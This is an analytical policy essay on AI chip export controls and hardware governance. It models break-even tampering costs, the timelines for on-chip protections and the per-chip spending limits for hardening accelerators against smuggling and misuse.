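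Supporters reply that the tracking would be limited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says companies would keep the location data and tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in government backdoor, because a location check gives nobody access to the owner's data. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States has "no idea" where its most important chips go and that the bill offers a practical remedy.

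The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objected in 2025 that a chip's location does not reveal who uses it. If BIS approved another 100,000 chips for South-East Asia because of such checks, and data centres rented a tenth of them to Chinese companies, those companies would gain the use of 10,000 chips without smuggling or tampering with any.

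## How does the comparison change during the years a chip is in use?

Before manufacturing begins, designers decide how hard a chip's circuits will be to attack, and the silicon can't be strengthened after the chip is sold. Owners may use the chip for years, while the prices of other ways to get compute keep changing. With smuggling as the next-best option, the break-even tampering cost for a top Nvidia chip rose about fifteenfold between July 2025 and December 2026.

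### The break-even at a given date

Someone who unlocks a chip halfway through its life gains only the years it has left. Let T be the chip's useful life, t its age, and b(t) the break-even, at that date's prices, for a chip with its whole life ahead of it. The break-even for the older chip is then:

B(t) = b(t) × (T − t)/T

The earlier examples assumed that chips are useful for two years, but a buyer with few alternatives may keep them longer. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in February 2026 that American data centres were retiring H200s, which Chinese companies still wanted. The invented example below therefore uses four years. A new rule closes the cheapest route before the second year, and Chinese chips fill part of the gap before the third.

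| Start of year | Break-even for a chip with its full life ahead | Share of life left | Break-even for this chip | If defeating the chip costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | 100% | $15,000 | Just strong enough |
| 2 | $40,000 | 75% | $30,000 | $15,000 too weak |
| 3 | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 more than needed |
| 4 | $20,000 | 25% | $5,000 | $10,000 more than needed |

The four break-evens average exactly $15,000, so this design matches the average but still fails in the second year. A chip that someone unlocks that year stays unlocked for the rest of its life. A $30,000 design would hold throughout, but half its strength would be unnecessary at launch and five-sixths of it in year 4.

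The table assumes that the attacker expects current prices to last. Suppose instead that the alternative is renting by the year and the attacker correctly predicts the rents. Tampering then saves $3,750 in the first year, $10,000 in the second and $5,000 in each of the last two. The attacker would pay up to $23,750 to tamper at launch, so the $15,000 design would be too weak from the start.

The cost of tampering can change too, especially if the main deterrent is the risk of ruining the chip, since that deterrent partly adjusts to the chip's market price. In the earlier example, with $2,000 of labour per attempt and one chip in five ruined, each successful unlock of a $30,000 chip cost $10,000. That falls to $5,000 if the chip's price drops to $10,000, and rises to $17,500 if a shortage instead doubles the price to $60,000.

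### How long new protections take

In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, plus 4 years to deploy them widely. Ansari still used those figures in April 2026, but they are now mainly of historical interest. At the fastest rate, a company that started in 2024 would have finished development by mid-2026, but the only mechanism in commercial use is still Nvidia's location software.

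Petrie and Aarne's total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is counted from when a manufacturer begins active work. If one began now, that period would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Hardware built into the chip will almost certainly miss that target.

Weaker measures could arrive much sooner:

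| Measure | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks through firmware | Perhaps six months | IAPS, reported by Transformer |
| Checks using features already on the chips | About a year | Avellar |
| Protected areas on the chip that run only approved code, secure enough for verification | 1–4 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Major change to a chip's architecture | 2–3 years | Transformer |
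| New hardware in all leading designs | 1–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Older chips no longer useful at the frontier | Another 2.7–3.9 years | Petrie and Aarne, using Epoch AI's data |

Location checks can be quick because, as Petrie told Transformer, Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that every delay leaves more chips without a governance mechanism. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise predicts that a significant fraction of the world's compute will stay outside any hardware governance regime during a long transition.

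Older chips without a mechanism could quickly become a smaller share of world compute once the new chips arrive. If world compute keeps growing 3.3x a year and every new chip has a mechanism, the older ones will make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. But they will still exist. The ungoverned stock was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. It would reach about 73 million after a year's growth, and about 240 million if the new chips were delayed by another year. One percent of 73 million H100e is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

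### What moves the benchmark

| Change | Usual effect on the break-even | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule closes a cheap route | Rises | The attacker has to use a dearer one |
| Regulators license more sales | Falls | Approved buyers no longer need smugglers |
| Chinese factories make more chips | Falls | Queues shorten and prices drop |
| More rental capacity opens to the attacker | Falls | Rents drop |
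| Algorithms improve, and the attacker has a fixed goal | Falls or stays the same | A smaller order may fit within a cheaper route |
| Algorithms improve, and a frontier developer has no other route left | Rises | Each unlocked chip is worth more |
| Faster chips come out | Falls | The old chip's work is cheaper to replace |

If a new generation halved the price of compute on every route, the price of a smuggled H100e would fall from $45,000 to $22,500 and that of a governed one from $30,000 to $15,000. The break-even would also halve, to $7,500, without any change in policy.

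Policy has moved faster than chip design. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Reuters, this left a gap that allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. At the end of 2025, Trump allowed H200 sales to China. In November 2026, the US government restricted large rentals and Nvidia stopped shipping licensed H200s. A major chip redesign begun in January 2025 would probably still be unfinished.

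The November rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre changes tenants. Changing the rules for an old chip is therefore far easier than changing its circuits.

The rule may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to the official announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing it.

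Changes to one route also affect the prices of others. Nine months before the rule, the Institute for Security and Technology said that tighter limits on renting could push companies towards smuggled hardware, while more H200 sales could reduce the demand for renting. In April, Chatham House described a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. By December, resellers were complaining of shortages. A designer choosing a level of protection for 2030 is unlikely to predict the cheapest route, let alone its price.

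### Do controls speed up Chinese chips?

Export controls raise the break-even while they work, but they may also encourage China to build chips that later lower it. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He argues that chip controls are having the same effect, and notes that Huawei's shipments rose to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

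Those figures show that Huawei is growing, but not how fast it would have grown without the controls. Other support for the argument is mostly theoretical or historical. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation, while very lax ones let it keep buying through loopholes. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. It also cites Chinese memory makers' plans to ship an advanced kind of high-bandwidth memory by 2026. Production was still small in the autumn, so catching up may take longer than planned.

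American policy also limits the supply of Chinese chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The satellite comparison doesn't account for this, because foreign companies could build satellites without American parts much more easily than SMIC can make chips without the most advanced lithography machines.

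Beijing's behaviour is probably the best evidence that relaxing the controls wouldn't remove China's incentive to develop its own chips. The Institute for Security and Technology found that permission to buy H200s did not appear to change China's push for domestic chips. It cites reports that Beijing sometimes approved imports only if the buyer also bought enough domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. However, the institute warns that each extra layer of monitoring could strengthen China's wish to rely on its own compute. Location checks and usage licences could therefore have this effect even if they never stop a chip from being used.

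Research on innovation does little to settle the question. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% after American technology restrictions, compared with applications to the European and world patent bodies. It suggests that a smaller American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate. But companies that can't sell in America also have less reason to patent there, and patents are a poor measure of how many AI chips a country can make. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the semiconductor controls. It also cites a Brookings article arguing that controls may be accelerating Chinese progress, though the argument is about engineers learning to use limited compute more efficiently.

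Controls may well increase demand for Chinese chips, but nobody has shown how much sooner they make those chips available. If the effect is large, protections that take a long time to develop lose the most value. Suppose that, without controls, tampering would save an attacker $10,000 per chip every year. Controls raise this to $20,000 for two years, but then Chinese chips reduce it to $5,000. A governed chip launched at the start and used for four years has a total break-even of $50,000, compared with $40,000 without controls. If a redesign delays the launch by two years, the break-even is only $20,000, half what it would be without controls.

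### Fixed silicon, firmware and expiring licences

| Protection | What the defender can change after sale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits in the chip | Almost nothing | A flaw or outdated cryptography lasts as long as the chip |
| Parts added to existing chips | The added part, if the owner cooperates | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Firmware | Rules and software defences | A stolen signing key could affect every chip |
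| Expiring licence | Whether the chip may keep running, and on what terms | An attacker may disable the licence check |

Circuits inside the chip are the hardest for attackers to reach, but Ansari notes that when an encryption method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the only fix is to replace the hardware. Added parts are a compromise. For example, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that links an accelerator to others with one that also enforces the rules. This could be quicker than redesigning the accelerator, and another company might be able to do it without the chipmaker's help.

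Firmware can be changed even faster. A chip with secure boot checks the manufacturer's digital signature before it runs new firmware, and rollback protection blocks older versions. Without rollback protection, an owner could install an update, prove it to the regulator and then reinstall the flawed version. But an update can't strengthen a chip's enclosure, so in the invented four-year example, firmware could supply the extra $15,000 of resistance in year 2 only if the cheapest attack was on the software. An attacker could also disturb the voltage while the chip checks the signature, which can make some chips accept unauthorised code.

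Attackers could also target the update channel, as they could the licensing authority's key. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, warns that anyone who gets a manufacturer's private signing key can send malicious firmware with a valid signature to an entire fleet. If stealing the signing key for an AI chip's firmware cost $100 million and unlocked 100,000 chips, tampering would cost $1,000 per chip, however well the chips resisted physical attacks in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring several parties to approve updates, as Petrie does for licences, but an objection from one party could delay an urgent repair.

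Firmware expiry dates deal with owners who refuse to update. In a design from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a clock on the device tracks the limited lifetime of each firmware version, and the device locks if the owner hasn't installed a new version before the current one expires. The first versions might expire quickly, and later ones could last longer once engineers had found most of the bugs. Everyone would also have to switch at about the same time. Otherwise a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter version, then break the new rules while they could not.

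Short licence lifetimes limit how long attackers can use a known software flaw, but they also make honest owners depend on a reliable supply of updates. O'Gara and colleagues note that many frontier developers want to disconnect their systems from outside networks for security, so someone might have to carry the updates in by hand. Expiry can't help once an owner has disabled the clock or the lock, so even a licence that can change every month still depends on some fixed protection.

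### Keeping the option to harden later

A defender who doesn't know next year's break-even can pay a little now to make later hardening possible. Suppose the manufacturer can include strong protection from the start for $200 per chip, or spend $30 on a mounting and connection for it and add the protection later for $220 if it becomes necessary. With a 30% chance of needing it, the expected cost of waiting is $30 + 0.3 × $220, or $96 per chip. Waiting is cheaper if the chance is below about 77%.

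This calculation assumes that the protection would arrive before attackers unlocked the chips. If attackers could unlock them within weeks and the upgrade took a year, the defender would have to pay for the upgrade in advance or accept the loss.

Policymakers can write a similar option into the rules, as in CSET's plan for a trial period for location checks. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposed letting certain foreign companies buy up to 200 H100e a year without a licence, or about 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Exporters could qualify after 60 days with location checks, or after ten months with ways to limit a misused chip's performance. BIS could revoke the certificate if a protection failed.

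Burga argues that requiring the mechanisms on every chip could force companies to install them before they work well, whereas easier access to foreign markets would reward companies that improved them. Burga's scheme would have amended the worldwide rule of January 2025, but BIS has since rescinded that rule and would have to attach the scheme to something else.

Revoking a certificate stops further sales under the easier rules, but it doesn't strengthen the chips already abroad. Those chips can be upgraded only if their owners agree, and an owner planning to tamper would refuse. A regulator could make the next licence conditional on the upgrade, which gives the defender a reason to install a reliable expiry mechanism at the start, even if the rest of the protection can wait.

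## What does hardening cost, and how much of it is worth buying?

Nobody seems to have published a full per-chip cost for hardening an AI accelerator. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require the Commerce Secretary to analyse the costs of chip security mechanisms and recommend a cost-effective set, which suggests that Congress doesn't have the figures either. Engineers' published numbers and some assumed prices still allow rough estimates. Suppose the defender hardens one million exported chips that sell for $30,000 each. Every $1 million of fixed cost then adds $1 per chip.

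### Firmware fixes

Firmware costs almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the expense is engineering. One common fix, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is to repeat critical steps several times so that the chip can detect voltage tampering during any one of them. If 50 engineers at $300,000 a year spent two years on such fixes, the work would cost $30 million, or $30 per chip across a million chips.

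The government has costs too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million by 2031, or $12 per chip. It puts the cost to companies of supplying information to the Commerce Department at less than $214 million a year. That figure leaves out the security mechanisms themselves, because the estimate doesn't treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

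### Security circuits on the chip

Petrie's off-switch would put 10,000 licence-checking blocks of under 40,000 transistors each on a chip. That is at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, so on these figures the claim that they would take up less than 1% is correct.

The blocks may well need to grow. The circuit that checks a licence's signature uses about 36,000 transistors (9,000 logic gates at four each), which leaves only 4,000 for everything else in the block, including the defences that Ansari doubts would fit. If those defences tripled the size of each block, all 10,000 blocks would use 1.5% of the chip's transistors. They might take up a larger share of its area, because memory cells pack more tightly than logic.

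The extra silicon is cheap. If a finished die costs $300 to make, 0.5% of it costs $1.50. If the blocks displaced arithmetic circuits and the chip lost 0.5% of its performance, the buyer of a $30,000 chip would lose $150 worth of performance. Petrie warns that the blocks could complicate the physical layout. If that added $50 million in design and testing, the cost spread over a million chips would be $50 per chip.

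A faulty block could also shut down a chip that has a valid licence. If each block had a 1 in 10 million chance of failing in service, about 0.1% of chips would fail, costing $30 per chip sold. At 1 in a million, the cost would be about $300. Petrie thinks the methods chipmakers already use for other circuits would keep this risk down.

His estimate of the data each chip must send out, about 10 kilobytes, looks too low for this many blocks. Each block sends a 16-byte random number with its licence request, so 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. That is still very little, but a developer who keeps a data centre offline would have to make sure that the data contained no secrets.

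### Sealed enclosures

An enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Petrie and Aarne consider putting a barrier between the chip and its cooling plate, but the barrier would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. The enclosure could instead surround both the chip and the plate, with air passing through metal-coated foam or coolant through protected pipes. A box around a whole tray or rack would be quicker to design, because it would not have to fit each type of chip so closely.

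Large boxes make repairs harder. If 6% of chips fail within two years, a sealed tray of eight has a 39% chance of containing at least one dead chip, and a rack of 72 is almost certain to. Ideally nobody would open the box, so the maker would have to include spare chips. Five spares for every 72 working chips, which is roughly the average number of failures, would add about $2,100 to the cost of each working chip. Spares wouldn't suit every system, because in a grid layout such as Google's, one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others.

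Small boxes avoid the spares but need more encryption, because more data travels outside them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take computing power equal to 0.5% of the chip's. Encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take 3%, and encrypting memory traffic would take 11%. At $30,000 a chip, those shares are worth $150, $900 and $3,300, although dedicated encryption circuits could reduce these costs.

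An enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering will sometimes do so by mistake. One false alarm per 1,000 chips each year would ruin 2,000 of the million chips over two years. If those chips had half their value left on average, the loss would be $30 million, or $30 for each of the million chips. An enclosure that only preserves evidence of tampering avoids this loss, and it probably doesn't need a battery.

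Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would find the extra cost a significant burden at 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances ($300 to $600 on a $30,000 chip), 5% if regulations require the hardware ($1,500) and 20% if senior leaders support it ($6,000). The cost of the spares alone would exceed every threshold except the $6,000 one.

### Inspections and lost sales

The cost of inspections depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Based on the Congressional Budget Office's staff costs, two inspectors cost about $9,200 a week. With travel and preparation, a week-long visit might cost $20,000. Two visits a year would cost $4 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $400 per chip at a site with 100.

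Avellar therefore recommends saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. Nvidia will pay some of the cost of visits, because it has promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Lost sales could cost more than the engineering. If hardening cut a million sales by 1%, and each lost sale would have earned $15,000 in profit, the loss would be $150 million, or about $150 per hardened chip. There is some reason to worry about this, since American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

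The size of the effect on sales is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that a rating agency may downgrade Nvidia. The agency's concerns included stricter export controls, smuggling allegations and the lack of a clear successor to the chief executive, so its warning is weak evidence of how tamper-resistant chips would affect sales.

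### The spending limit

The most a defender should spend on each chip is:

spending limit per chip = V × D ÷ N

V is the value to the defender of denying an attacker one H100e, D is the number of H100e that hardening denies, and N is the number of chips to harden.

In the running example, spending $50 on each of a million chips costs $50 million. If this raises the tampering cost from $5,000 to $15,000, the company with $450 million gets 2,857 fewer units, and the defender spends $17,500 per unit denied. If smuggling is no longer possible and the same $50 raises the tampering cost to $30,000, the company gets 5,357 fewer units, and the defender spends about $9,300 per unit denied. If denying a unit is worth $30,000 to the defender, hardening is worth up to about $86 per chip in the first case and $161 in the second.

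| Option | Illustrative cost per chip | Below $86? | Below $161? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware fixes | $30 | Yes | Yes |
| Security circuits, no lost performance | $82 | Barely | Yes |
| Security circuits, 0.5% lost performance | $230 | No | No |
| Sealed rack with spares, network encryption and false alarms | $2,280, before the box itself | No | No |
| Two inspections a year for two years, 10,000-chip sites | $8 | Yes | Yes |
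| Two inspections a year for two years, 100-chip sites | $800 | No | No |

These costs exclude lost sales. Losing 1% of sales would put every option above the $86 limit, and all except inspections of large sites above $161.

An option can also cost less than the limit and still be a bad purchase. Raising the tampering cost from $5,000 to $10,000 denies 1,607 units, which justifies spending up to $48 per chip. Raising it from $10,000 to $15,000 denies another 1,250, which justifies up to $38 more. If the first step costs $20 per chip and the second $60, the total of $80 is below the $86 limit, but the defender should buy only the first step because the second costs more than $38.

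Little evidence supports any particular value of V. One clue is the 25% tariff on H200s sold to China, which comes to $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. If that payment were enough to make up for China having the chip, denying one H100e would be worth only $7,500, and the $86 limit would fall to $21. But officials may also have counted Nvidia's profits, in which case the implied value would be higher.

Market prices are not a much better guide. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. That is their market value, but the harm from a chip that helps train a dangerous model could be far greater.

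### Three attackers at late-2026 prices

The same formula gives higher limits at recent prices. Suppose tampering currently costs $5,000 per H100e, and hardening would raise that above the cost of the next-best route. A lab or covert project that can lawfully buy a governed B300 would pay $35,000 per H100e over two years, including power.

The state in this example is China, which would first have to smuggle the governed chips. If smuggling adds $100,000 per B300, or $40,000 per H100e, each H100e costs China $80,000 after tampering. The attackers' budgets are also assumptions, except for the $1 billion that Petrie suggests for a covert project.

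| Attacker | Next-best route, cost per H100e | H100e by tampering | H100e by next-best route | Spending limit per exported chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial lab, $450 million, can rent | Renting at $4 an hour, $70,080 | 11,250 | 6,421 | $145 |
| Commercial lab, $450 million, cannot rent | Smuggled B300s, $157,500 | 11,250 | 2,857 | $252 |
| Covert project, $1 billion | Smuggled B300s, $157,500 | 25,000 | 6,349 | $560 |
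| State, $10 billion | Huawei 950DT at 30% utilisation, $156,700 | 125,000 | 63,816 | $1,836 |

For many commercial labs, the true limit is zero, because a lab that can comply with the rules for $3,000 has no reason to spend $5,000 on tampering. A lab that can rent compute also wouldn't tamper if it expected to lose more than about $30,000 per H100e from getting caught. The larger limit applies to labs that can no longer rent chips, and there may now be many of them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November rule.

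The case for spending more on hardening is clearest for the covert project, which has few other good ways to get compute and probably lacks a state's laboratories. If they worked, security circuits at $82 to $230 per chip would be worth buying to stop a single project of this size.

The state's figure is much less reliable. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate. If hardening had only a 10% chance of stopping the state, the limit would fall to $184. To replace the chips it could have unlocked, the state would also need about 128,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, which is 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If it couldn't get that many, hardening would deny it more compute and the limit would rise. If a treaty also covered Chinese chips, the comparison would be with hidden chips instead.

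The same design protects against every attacker, so the defender can add up the spending limits for all the attackers it would stop. Stopping ten labs that could no longer rent compute would justify ten times as much spending as stopping one, as long as each could have tampered with that many chips.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below changes one input at a time for the covert project, whose limit is $560 in the main case.

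| Input | Main case | Lower value and resulting limit | Higher value and resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such projects | 1 | 0: $0 | 10: $5,595 |
| Value of a denied H100e | $30,000 | $7,500: $140 | $150,000: $2,798 |
| Chips to harden | 1 million | 250,000: $2,238 | 4 million: $140 |
| Chance that hardening works | 100% | 10%: $56 | – |
| Tampering cost before hardening, per H100e | $5,000 | $0: $667 | $50,000: $162 |
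| Next-best route, per H100e | $157,500 | $45,000: $83 | $315,000: $655 |

The price of the next-best route affects the limit much more when that price is low than when it is high. Doubling the price from $157,500 raises the limit by only 17%, because at $157,500 the project has already lost three-quarters of its potential compute. A defender can therefore use a rough estimate of smuggling prices during a shortage, when prices are high, but needs a better one when smuggled chips are cheap. Unlike the limit, the break-even tampering cost rises by a dollar for every dollar added to the price of the next-best route.

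The data are too poor to estimate three of the inputs: how many projects would tamper, how much a denied unit is worth, and how likely the protection is to work. If one project would tamper, a denied unit is worth $7,500, and the protection has a 10% chance of working, hardening is worth at most $14 per chip. With ten projects, $150,000 per denied unit, and protection that is certain to work, the limit is about $28,000, nearly the price of the chip.

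Some decisions don't need a precise limit. Against one covert project, firmware fixes at $30 per chip would be worthwhile with a 6% chance of working. Even if the box itself were free, the sealed rack would be worthwhile only if there were at least five such projects and it was almost certain to work.

### Reasons to spend more

Engineers could easily misjudge how strong a protection is. Suppose the true tampering cost is equally likely to be half the intended figure, equal to it, or one and a half times as much. In the running example, a design meant to cost attackers $15,000 would deny an average of 2,190 units. A design meant to cost them $30,000 would deny 2,857 even if it turned out half as strong as intended. The extra 667 units justify spending another $20 per chip. This is a good reason to aim above the break-even tampering cost, but it doesn't raise the $86 spending limit, because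 hardening can't deny the company more than 2,857 units while smuggling remains an option.

Uncertainty about enforcement raises how much is worth spending on hardening. If there is a 30% chance that smuggling will be stopped while the chips are in use, the expected value of hardening rises from $86 to about $108 per chip, provided the hardening is strong enough whether or not smuggling is stopped.

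The risk of a single flaw that unlocks every chip is a stronger argument for spending on hardening. If a leaked program cut the tampering cost from $15,000 to zero, the company would get 15,000 units instead of 10,000. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of such a flaw, and adding a second, different licence check would reduce this to 4%. The second check would save 800 units on average, worth $24 per chip. With ten such companies, it would be worth $240 per chip, because all of them could use the same program. This justifies spending on varied designs and quick repairs, but not on a thicker enclosure, which wouldn't address a software flaw.

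The limit is highest for functions that attackers can't avoid by getting compute elsewhere. If every source of compute required a licence, and tampering cost more than the $50,000 that the company in the running example would pay, the company would get no chips. Hardening would then deny it all 12,857 units and be worth up to $386 per chip.

Congress may move slightly in that direction. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Chip Security Act does not go that far, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Even with Foster's licences, attackers could still use older or Chinese chips, so the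 $386 figure is far from applying.

### Reasons to spend less

Hardware protection may arrive too late. If there is only a 40% chance that the same routes and rules will still matter when new hardware reaches customers, the $86 limit falls to $34. This risk is much smaller for firmware, which could be ready within months.

The money could also do more if it were spent on staff at BIS. The $50 million in the running example would pay for about 208 people for a year, compared with the ten that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require. That $50 million is 11% of the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS in 2027. Nobody knows how much smuggling 208 more people would stop, but a regulator that can't follow up its existing leads should probably hire more staff before it pays for sealed racks.

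Another way to save money is to harden fewer chips. Ilhan and colleagues propose giving the strongest assurance to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. If a quarter of the million exported chips accounted for all the tampering risk, the defender could spend up to $343 on each of those and nothing on the rest. But smugglers could then buy the unprotected chips. The approach would work only if those chips were too slow to be useful, or if attackers had no cheap way to get them.
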